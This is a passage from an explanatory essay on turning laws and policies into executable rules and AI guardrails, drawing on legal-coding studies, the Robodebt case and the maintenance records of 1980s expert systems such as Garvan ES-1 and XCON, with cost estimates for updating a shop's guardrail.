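  rule entitled under condition owns_second_home
  consequence not fulfilled
```

When both conditions hold, the exception wins. The code is nearly as short as the sentence, but whoever writes it has to answer questions that the sentence leaves open:

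- Is monthly income what the household earned that month, or a twelfth of what it earned that year?
- Does the current date mean the day of the application or the month that the benefit covers?
- Is a lodger a member of the household?
- What happens if nobody knows whether the family owns a second home?

If a law gives a household a benefit unless it owns a second home, the word "unless" doesn't settle whether the household qualifies when there is no evidence either way. Blawx, a tool that lets lawyers assemble rules from blocks on a screen, makes this question hard to overlook because it has separate blocks for "it is false that" and "there is no evidence that". With the first block, the household gets the benefit only once somebody has established that it owns no second home, whereas with the second it gets the benefit unless somebody shows that it does own one.

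Perron and Logie, two Canadian government lawyers writing in a personal capacity, used Blawx to encode the definition of "navigable water" in a federal act. The definition and the provisions that modify it take up about half a page. One provision adds, "for greater certainty", that the definition excludes artificial irrigation channels and drainage ditches. Canadian drafters normally use that phrase to restate what a law already means, but Perron and Logie decided that it created an exception here. A colleague who knew the act then pointed out that some irrigation channels resemble ordinary navigable waters in size and function, so they narrowed the exception.

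As a result, Perron and Logie's program can classify an artificial irrigation channel as navigable water, which nobody would expect from reading that provision alone. They think their reading is probably correct but accept that further research could change it. A programmer working without a lawyer would probably have coded the provision literally.

They left the user to judge whether there is "a reasonable likelihood" that vessels will use the water, rather than trying to define the phrase. Their program takes the user's answer as a fact and works out what follows from it.

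### What averaging income cost in Australia

Using average income in place of actual income caused one of the best-known failures of official software. Australian welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but a government scheme that became known as Robodebt often took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging would show an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, including those without work, and the government would demand back benefits the person had been entitled to.

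In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Officials had chosen to use averages, so the error wasn't a slip in translating a clause, and testing whether the program divided correctly would not have revealed it. But the case shows how much harm a wrong reading of the law can do once software applies it to everyone.

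Outsiders can rarely check official code against the law. According to the Georgetown report, no US government agency publishes the code that decides who is eligible for benefits.

### Code that runs and code that is right

Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, collected 591 provisions of French law that lawyers and programmers had translated into Catala. The provisions covered housing benefits, family allowances, inheritance and income tax. The researchers kept 89 for testing. With no examples, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid Catala for only 2% of them. One example raised this to 46%, and 16 examples raised it to 89%. The best of the smaller models they trained on 416 of the translations reached 93%.

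Code with valid syntax obeys Catala's grammar, but it could still give the heating benefit to everyone except poor households. The researchers had too few tests to check whether the generated code calculated the right amounts, so they measured its similarity to the human-written version. The best model scored 61% on CodeBLEU, which compares wording, structure and the flow of values.

That score is hard to interpret because similarity to the human version isn't the same as correctness either. One model wrote "on or before 30 April" where the human version had "before 1 May", and lost marks even though the conditions are equivalent. Another model's output left out an exception introduced by "sauf", the French for "except". Other outputs contained invented end dates. The correct dates weren't in the provisions, and the human translators presumably took them from later amendments. A model that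 sees one provision at a time can't detect that a later law replaced it.

The models also received human-written definitions of the legal concepts and types of data in each provision. In the heating example, somebody would already have defined "monthly income". Lorenzo and colleagues expect the output to save time for the lawyer and programmer working together, but they don't claim that it is fit to use unedited.

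The Georgetown researchers started one step earlier, with the policy manuals. They studied the rules for SNAP, the US food-aid programme, and Medicaid, which provides health coverage mainly to people on low incomes, across seven states. They ran four experiments:

1. ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o answered questions about eligibility without the official manuals.
2. GPT-4o summarised the rules using passages retrieved from the manuals.
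3. GPT-4o filled in templates with each state's values, such as income limits.
4. Language models wrote software to decide who is eligible.

In the first experiment, completeness averaged only 2.0 out of 5 when the question asked for all the criteria at once, compared with 3.1 when it asked about one criterion. Supplying the manuals didn't solve this. The second experiment produced 228 answers, which two people scored from 1 to 5. The ranges below are averages for the lowest and highest of six states:

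| Programme | Accuracy | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 4.2–4.8 | 1.7–3.2 | 2.6–3.8 |
| Medicaid | 4.3–5.0 | 2.3–2.9 | 3.4–4.4 |

One of the worst answers listed an age of 53 to 59 as a condition for food aid in Georgia, apparently because GPT-4o had retrieved the conditions of a work programme. Some manuals are more than 1,000 pages long, and a model given only a few passages can easily miss a condition stated elsewhere. The two scorers weren't experts in the states' policies, so they may have missed some errors.

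A guardrail built from an incomplete summary can be bad even if every sentence in the summary is accurate. For example, "The agent may issue refunds for returned goods" may be true, but a guardrail built from that sentence alone would let the agent refund $700 without the required approval.

The researchers compared the values from the third experiment with human-verified values and judged the software from the fourth on its logic and its coverage of the policy. They concluded that models translate policy best when the logic is simple and the instructions are detailed. Templates also helped, but people still had to review the output repeatedly when policies were complex.

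### Where translations lose the law

**Cross-references.** Horner and colleagues had models translate part of Australia's consumer code for telecoms companies into defeasible deontic logic, a notation for obligations, permissions and prohibitions that can override one another. Under one clause, a company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a condition meaning "has complied with clause (c)", but their translation of clause (c) included nothing that could make this condition true. The program therefore had no way to register that a company had complied with clause (c).

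Names cause the same problem on a smaller scale. For complaints that a company can resolve in 15 days, models wrote `resolveIn15Days` in one place and `resolvedBy15Days` in another. A person can see that these mean the same thing, but a logic program treats them as unrelated facts. Giving the models a list of the names already in use made things worse, because the models began to use those names where they didn't belong.

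**"Only if".** The clause on closing complaints also shows how a translation can lose a prohibition. One incomplete version consisted of four permissions, including

`complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)`

where [P] means "permitted". Each was correct, but the version lacked the general rule

`complaint(X) ⇒ [O] -closeComplaint(X)`

where [O] means "obligatory" and the minus sign means "not". Without it, nothing forbids a company from closing a complaint whenever it likes. Whether this matters depends on where the rules run. Cedar, the access-rule language from AWS, denies any request that no rule permits, so the four permissions would be enough there. In a system that allows whatever no rule forbids, they would have no effect at all.

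**Exceptions.** Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*, had Llama 3.3 70B translate rules from the UK's Highway Code into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can run. Rule 175 requires drivers to stop at the line "unless the light is green", and lets them go on at amber only if they have already crossed the line or are too close to stop safely. The model wrote, in effect:

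- you must stop if the light is not green;
- you can go on if the light is amber and you have crossed the line or are too close to stop safely.

Because an amber light is not green, a driver who is too close to stop gets instructions both to stop and to continue, and the translation gives neither priority. A human reader takes the second sentence of the original rule as an exception to the first. Dal Pont and colleagues leave priorities and exceptions for future work.

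Three reviewers assessed the translations of four rules, including this one. By majority, they judged three faithful to the original, but only one fully correct after the syntax check. The check had flagged errors in two of the rules for the system to repair, and the reviewers found that it had fixed neither. Four rules are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a translation can convey the sense of a rule and still not work as a program.

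*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) tested a custom version of ChatGPT-5 on Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 6 lists the grounds on which an organisation may process personal data. The model wrote if-then rules, which lawyers reviewed, and a first version of a logic program. Researchers could then convert the program to PROLEG, a system originally developed for Japanese civil law that separates general rules from exceptions.

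One ground is consent, which people must give freely. If a company offers a service only to people who consent to processing that the service doesn't need, this counts against the consent being free, but it is one factor among several. The model dropped the words "inter alia" (among other things) and produced a rule that such consent is never free. It also narrowed "vital interests" to life and physical integrity, although the lawyers thought the phrase could cover property. Elsewhere it added a condition about an "EU legal mandate" that isn't in the text.

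Each change makes the rule easier to run, because a computer can test a fixed condition more easily than weigh several considerations. The resulting rule looks more precise than the law but is wrong in some cases the law deliberately left open. A model could do the same to the shop's pressure clause by turning it into a ban on mentioning deadlines to bereaved customers.

### Experts' versions also differ

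Measuring the error rate of a translation requires a correct version to compare it with. In the Australian trial, the best combined score came from a version of GPT-4o trained on other parts of the same code. It produced 45 rules, of which 36 fully matched one of the 52 that experts had written. Its precision was 80% and its recall 69%.

Some of the apparent errors were improvements on the experts' encoding. One clause requires a company to explain its priorities to customers who are unhappy with the timetable or who ask for urgent treatment. The experts had encoded this duty only for the unhappy customers. Some models included both groups, as the clause does, and lost marks for the extra rules.

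Horner and colleagues also cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. When they worked alone, none of their rules matched exactly and only about 3% matched in meaning. After they agreed on a common set of terms, 26–53% matched in meaning. GPT-4o's 69% is higher, but it translated different texts and had learned from training examples how one group of experts liked to write rules.

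Even careful coders can disagree like this, because a law can have more than one defensible reading, and programs with different structures can give the same verdict in every case. Comparing verdicts on test cases is therefore more useful for a guardrail than comparing code. The experiment also suggests that a shop should define terms such as "refund" and "order" before anyone drafts a rule.

### Translating once or asking every time

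Perron and Logie compared their hand-written program with ChatGPT, which answered questions about the same act directly. GPT-4o mini correctly concluded that the Ottawa River is navigable water and that an artificial irrigation channel isn't, but its reasons were mostly wrong. It misquoted the definition, overlooked the provision on irrigation channels, and invented that provision's wording when asked about it. The larger GPT-4o found the right provisions but wrongly treated public use as a core requirement.

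The comparison is biased towards Blawx, because two lawyers had spent time encoding their own interpretation and then judged the answers against it. It also covers only a few questions, and the models are now old. Still, GPT-4o mini would have got full marks on a test of verdicts alone, even though it had invented rules that would eventually have produced wrong verdicts on other bodies of water.

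More recent work often combines the two approaches. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj and Holzenberger (2026) use tax rules that have been translated into logic programs in advance. A language model only has to turn each taxpayer's circumstances into facts, and a solver calculates the tax. On a set of invented tax cases, this greatly improved performance when the model also saw well-chosen examples. The estimated cost, including penalties for errors, fell well below what people pay in practice. Translating the rules in advance also lets an expert review them once, which would be impossible if a model interpreted the law afresh for every taxpayer.

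Other systems check the translation automatically. In *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), one component writes the code and another verifies it. The code has separate parts for whether a regulation applies, whether the company complied and what follows legally. The verifier could catch a missing exception, but it might also misread the regulation in the same way as the component that wrote the code. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) instead tests rules derived from Korean law against company records that exist independently of the system. It also cites a finding that language models apply a single amendment to a German statute exactly right only half the time, so even producing the current text of a law can introduce errors.

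Newer models have surpassed those used in the British and Australian trials, and syntax errors will probably become rare. The GDPR trial used a more recent model, and the lawyers' main objections concerned interpretation. Better models may also make fewer interpretive mistakes, but they can't determine which reading an agency should adopt when a law permits two.

### Drafting the shop's rules with a model

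*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) applies the same method to AI policies, using a language model to turn them into machine-readable rules. The results closely matched human-written versions, though ambiguous wording could still lead to incomplete or incorrect rules. Machine learning helps write the guardrail, which then runs as an ordinary rule.

Somebody still has to approve the draft. If a model translated each rule correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, a set of 45 rules, the size of the *LEANGUARD* policy for customer-service agents, would be entirely correct only about 10% of the time. Reading the code may not be enough to find the mistakes. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a researcher had ChatGPT-4 translate four legal statements into logic in 2024. The researcher checked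 the output at the time but noticed three of the failures only while preparing the paper.

To make the review easier, the shop can ask the model to list the choices it made. A manager who can't read code can still decide, for example, whether two $300 refunds on one order count as $600. The shop can also run the draft on last year's refunds and check every case where the result differs from what staff did.

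A logic tool can also search for unexpected outcomes. When Perron and Logie left every fact unspecified, Blawx listed 12 ways a body of water could count as navigable and 16 ways it could fail to. The shop could list every way a refund above $500 gets through. But the list would cover only facts that the code mentions, so it would miss the two $300 refunds if the code had no record of earlier payments.

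The shop can treat "distressed" in the pressure clause the way Perron and Logie treated "reasonable likelihood". A staff member or a trained classifier decides whether the term applies, and the manager approves only the rule that acts on that decision.

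## What upkeep cost in systems used for years

Once the manager has approved the rules, somebody has to keep them correct as the shop's products, customers and policy change. Some of the longest published records of such maintenance come from two expert systems of the 1980s, one at the Garvan Institute in Sydney and one at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. The Garvan system's task was similar to a guardrail's, since it gave each incoming case a verdict from a fixed list, though neither system was a guardrail on an AI model.

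### The thyroid system at the Garvan Institute

Garvan ES-1 interpreted thyroid test results and added a comment to the report for the patient's doctor. *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* (Gaines and Compton) reports that it went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. It grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) adds that its developers maintained it continuously until at least 1989. By then it was hard to change, and they could develop only about two rules a day.

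Typing in a rule was easy, but *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* explains that a new rule in such a system invariably affected its earlier performance. A rule written for one patient might also apply to others whose diagnoses had been correct, and somebody had to find those cases and fix the errors the new rule had introduced.

Compton and Jansen traced the problem to the way experts explain their decisions. In their view, experts justify why a decision is correct rather than report how they reached it, and the justification depends on the context. For example, a doctor who explains why a patient has one disease and not another names a feature that separates those two. The explanation is accurate, but a programmer who turns it into a general rule applies it to patients for whom the doctor wasn't comparing those diseases. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*,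 cites Compton's experience of an expert system that always needed one more essential change.

Compton and Jansen's remedy was ripple-down rules, which keep each correction in its context. When a rule gives a wrong verdict, the expert attaches an exception to it, and the program considers the exception only for cases where that rule applies. If a rule doesn't apply, the program moves to the next alternative. The last rule that applied gives the verdict, so the expert always knows which one to correct.

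Compton rebuilt Garvan ES-1 in this form with about 550 simpler rules. The rate of adding rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour, roughly a fortyfold increase assuming an eight-hour day. Productivity probably rose by less, because each new rule did less and the rebuild could draw on thousands of cases with known diagnoses.

#### One correction

Before the correction, the relevant part of the rebuilt system worked like this:

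```
no thyroid disorder
  except if T3 is low and FTI is low: diagnosis 32
    except if TSH is high: diagnosis 11
```

T3, FTI and TSH are measurements from thyroid blood tests. A new patient, case 41, had low T3, low FTI and high TSH, so the program gave diagnosis 11. The correct one was 15. The rule for diagnosis 11 had decided only one earlier case, number 25, and the expert could compare the two records:

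| | Case 25, correctly given diagnosis 11 | Case 41, should be diagnosis 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as sick | No | Yes |
| Recorded as ovulatory | Yes | No |
| Borderline TSH | Missing | High |

The expert could have required all three differences, which would have made a very narrow rule, but chose only the first. The correction was one more line under the rule for diagnosis 11:

```
      except if the patient is sick: diagnosis 15
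```

Case 25 keeps its diagnosis because that patient wasn't recorded as sick. The new line can't affect patients with normal TSH either, because the program never reaches it for them. If sickness later proves too broad a condition, the next wrong diagnosis will prompt an exception to the exception.

Case 41 is then stored with the other cases that have prompted a change. Compton and Jansen called these cornerstone cases. In a passage Richards quotes, they describe checking the verdicts on all of them after every change, which programmers now call regression testing.

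The shop could correct its pressure rule in the same way. Suppose the rule blocks every message that mentions a deadline to a bereaved customer, including the reminder about returning the coat. Staff would compare the reminder with the sales message that prompted the rule, and add an exception for deadlines on the customer's own rights. The exception would affect only messages that the rule used to block.

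Exceptions are less convenient when the policy changes. Richards notes that in the purer versions of the method, nobody edits or deletes a rule. To lower its refund limit from $500 to $300 in a ripple-down system, the shop would need an exception under every rule that mentions the limit, whereas in ordinary code it could change one number.

### Written and induced rules on the same patients

Researchers also tested whether a program could have learned the thyroid rules from cases. They used 8,000 cases to build each set of rules and another 1,514 to test it. Gaines and Compton report three results:

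| Method | Rules | Errors on the test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple-down rules written by hand | 550 | 2.8% |
| ID3, a program that induces decision trees | 502 | 2.71% |
| Induct, a program that induces ripple-down rules | 195 | 2.31% |

The best and worst error rates differ by about seven patients, which could easily be chance. It is also unclear whether the person who wrote the 550 rules had seen the test cases. Having seen them would make the hand-written rules look better than they were.

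In the soybean study, induced rules outperformed the experts' rules by a large margin, but the researchers hadn't corrected the experts' rules one mistake at a time. The thyroid expert did correct the rules this way, and the margin almost disappeared. Thyroid tests and soybean diseases differ in other ways, but the result supports the suspicion that much of learning's advantage in the early experiments came from comparing it with experts' first drafts.

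When Induct learned from all 9,514 cases, it produced a more compact rule set, with 174 rules and 478 conditions in total, compared with 731 conditions in the hand-written set. Gaines and Compton explain that the program can examine the statistics of every relevant case, whereas an expert responds to one mistake. The run took 154 seconds, but it required thousands of cases that had already been diagnosed. Gaines and Compton therefore suggest writing rules by hand at the start, when cases are scarce, and using induction later to shrink the rule set.

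Induct couldn't invent new attributes. At St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, experts who added rules to a later system also added new facts for the rules to use. Some were ranges of an existing measurement, which a program could have found with enough data. Others were outside what the system already recorded, so no amount of data on the old attributes would have produced them.

### Ten years of changing cases

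Gaines and Compton had a larger collection of 43,472 thyroid cases, from late 1979 to early 1990. To see how quickly learned rules go out of date, they split the cases by date into eight equal blocks, each covering a little over a year on average. They ran Induct on each block and tested the resulting rules on the other blocks.

| Block tested | Errors by rules learned from block 1 | Errors by rules learned from the block just before |
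|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 10.4% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 14.1% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 13.8% | 3.9% |
| 7 | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 12.3% | 3.8% |

By the last block, a hospital that had never updated its learned rules would have made about three times as many errors as one that had replaced them after every block. Even newly learned rules made several times as many errors on the next block as on the block they were learned from, where the error rate was mostly below 1%.

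Drift can mean that the cases change or that the correct answers change. Here it was probably mostly the cases, because a single set of rules learned from all ten years got only 0.46% of diagnoses wrong. That would be hard to achieve if the same test results had often called for one diagnosis in 1980 and another in 1989. The difference affects how much labeling upkeep requires. When new kinds of case appear, the old labels remain valid and staff need to label only the new cases, but a policy change makes some of the old labels wrong.

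In a second analysis, Gaines and Compton considered what would have happened if the hospital had retrained on all its past cases after every 500 new ones. The error rate fell below 2% for a period in the later years. It was much higher around 1984, when the hospital changed its procedures as development of the expert system began. They attribute the higher rate to the change in the data, not to the learning method. A redesigned contact form could also raise the error rate of the shop's classifier, even if the policy and the customers stayed the same.

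Both analyses are reconstructions, since nobody ran Induct in the hospital during those years. They assume that every case soon received a reliable diagnosis from somewhere, and getting an equally reliable judgment on each of the shop's messages would be expensive. Neither analysis includes a hand-written rule set left untouched for ten years, so they can't show whether written rules go out of date more slowly than learned ones. Maintainers worked on Garvan ES-1 continuously for five years, but that shows only that written rules needed upkeep too.

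One comparison suggests that written rules can handle unfamiliar cases better than learned methods. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a book appendix by supporters of the method, describes an IBM project to clean up Indian street addresses. Ripple-down rules, a commercial tool and two learning methods did about equally well on addresses from the area that supplied the training data, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from all over India. The appendix suggests this was because people had written down what an address should be, while the learning methods had picked up the statistics of one area.

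### Letting pathologists maintain the rules

The system at St Vincent's, called PEIRS, ran from about 1991 to 1995. A trainee chemical pathologist built it up to about 2,000 rules, adding all but 200 of them after it entered routine use. PEIRS went out of use when the hospital installed a new information system that couldn't send it cases. Maintaining a guardrail therefore includes maintaining its connections to other software as well as its rules.

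Members of the same group then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells ripple-down rules to medical laboratories. One customer's knowledge base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. The customer's pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. That comes to at most 98 hours, or two minutes a rule, which fits the company's figure of a minute or two for a typical addition. The largest knowledge base in use has about 16,000 rules. According to the appendix, Compton holds a small share in the company.

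These hours don't include the work of finding the mistakes. A pathologist who opens the program to add a rule has already read the report, seen that the comment is wrong and noticed why. That reading adds almost no work in laboratories where pathologists already check reports, but nobody at the shop routinely reads the agent's messages. *AgentTrust*'s self-written rules avoid this work because a language model supplies the verdict, so no expert confirms it.

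### XCON at Digital

Digital's customers could choose from thousands of computer parts, and many orders left out something essential or combined parts that didn't work together. XCON, first called R1, checked each order, added what was missing and worked out where each part should go. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that three earlier attempts to automate the job had failed, partly because conventional programs were hard to understand and change, a problem that explicit rules were supposed to solve.

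Polit, who worked at Digital, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that Carnegie Mellon University delivered R1 in 1980 with about 750 rules. Most of the Digital engineers who took it over had no expertise in AI, and none knew the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it. By then it had about 1,000 rules. Digital later set up a training programme for maintainers, with 14 weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system.

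XCON had 2,500 rules when Polit wrote about it and about 3,500 in Bobrow and colleagues' account. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. If each of those roughly 3,100 yearly changes had taken as long as adding a new rule to the original Garvan system, the work would have occupied about seven people full time. This estimate is rough because arranging components is a different task from choosing a diagnosis.

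The growth wasn't all repair work. Bobrow and colleagues break down about 2,500 of the added rules:

| Purpose of the added rules | Share |
|---|---|
| Major refinements of existing knowledge | Just under 40% |
| Minor refinements to improve the output | 10% |
| New types of computer | About 35% |
| New tasks, such as laying out cables | About 15% |

About half of these rules therefore exist because Digital sold new machines or wanted XCON to do more. Learning from past orders would not have removed that work, because a new component had no orders to learn from at launch, when Digital's engineers already knew how it fitted.

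Digital put more than 50 person-years into turning the XCON prototype into a product. For upkeep, it made one person responsible for wrong descriptions of parts, another for incorrect rules, another for missing rules and another for errors in the orders themselves. Bobrow and colleagues judged maintenance expensive but well worth it, since XCON configured more than 97% of orders for the VAX-11, one of Digital's main computers, and did so faster and more accurately than before. XCON was still in use when *Expert systems* (Shadbolt, 1989) described it as widely considered one of the most successful expert systems ever built.

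XCON performed satisfactorily, according to Soloway and colleagues, but it was becoming harder and harder to change. Digital therefore developed a new rule language, RIME, and rewrote XCON in it. As at the Garvan, the maintainers reorganised the rules rather than replacing them with a learned model.

### The price of one policy change

The Garvan figures allow an estimate of what one change would cost the shop. Suppose the manager decides that bereaved customers may receive reminders about their rights but no sales deadlines. Suppose also that this means changing five rules in a hand-written guardrail. In this example, the wages are invented, with whoever edits the guardrail earning $60 an hour and staff who read messages, at one a minute, earning $30 an hour. Whichever guardrail the shop uses, staff reread 500 test messages after the change and decide the correct verdicts under the new policy,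 but running the tests costs almost nothing.

| Guardrail | Changing it | Rereading the test messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules, at two a day | 20 hours of editing: $1,200 | $250 | $1,450 |
| Ripple-down rules, at ten an hour | 30 minutes of editing: $30 | $250 | $280 |
| Trained classifier | 5,000 new labels and a day of retraining: $2,980 | $250 | $3,230 |
| Policy-reading model | An hour spent rewording the policy: $60 | $250 | $310 |

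Each further ordinary rule adds $240, so for a change that affects k rules, editing is cheaper than relabelling and retraining if

240k < 2,980

which holds up to 12 rules. If a language model writes the new training examples and staff check only 500 of them, changing the classifier costs $730 and the limit falls to three rules. With ripple-down rules, editing stays cheaper than full relabelling up to almost 500 rules. The speed at which people can safely edit the rules therefore matters more here than whether the guardrail is written or learned.

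The policy-reading model saves $1,140 compared with ordinary rules, but it costs more to run. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for a machine, SingGuard costs about 0.4 cents a message in slow mode and about 0.04 cents in hybrid mode, while rules cost next to nothing. The extra running cost cancels the saving after about 280,000 messages in slow mode and about three million in hybrid mode. At 1,000 messages a day, that takes nine months in slow mode and more than eight years in hybrid mode. At 100,000 a day, it takes three days in slow mode and a month in hybrid mode.

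These sums assume that all the guardrails work equally well, which is doubtful for a clause about pressure. They also assume that five rules can express the change and that an edit to the shop's rules takes as long as an edit to thyroid rules.

For ripple-down rules and the policy-reading model, most of the upkeep cost is for rereading test messages. The shop could reread only the messages on which the old and new versions of the guardrail disagree. If there were 40 of those, the work would cost $20 instead of $250. But this would miss any message that the new policy forbids and both versions allow, a mistake that SingGuard often made. The shop would also need to add some messages that clearly break the new wording and check that the guardrail stops them.
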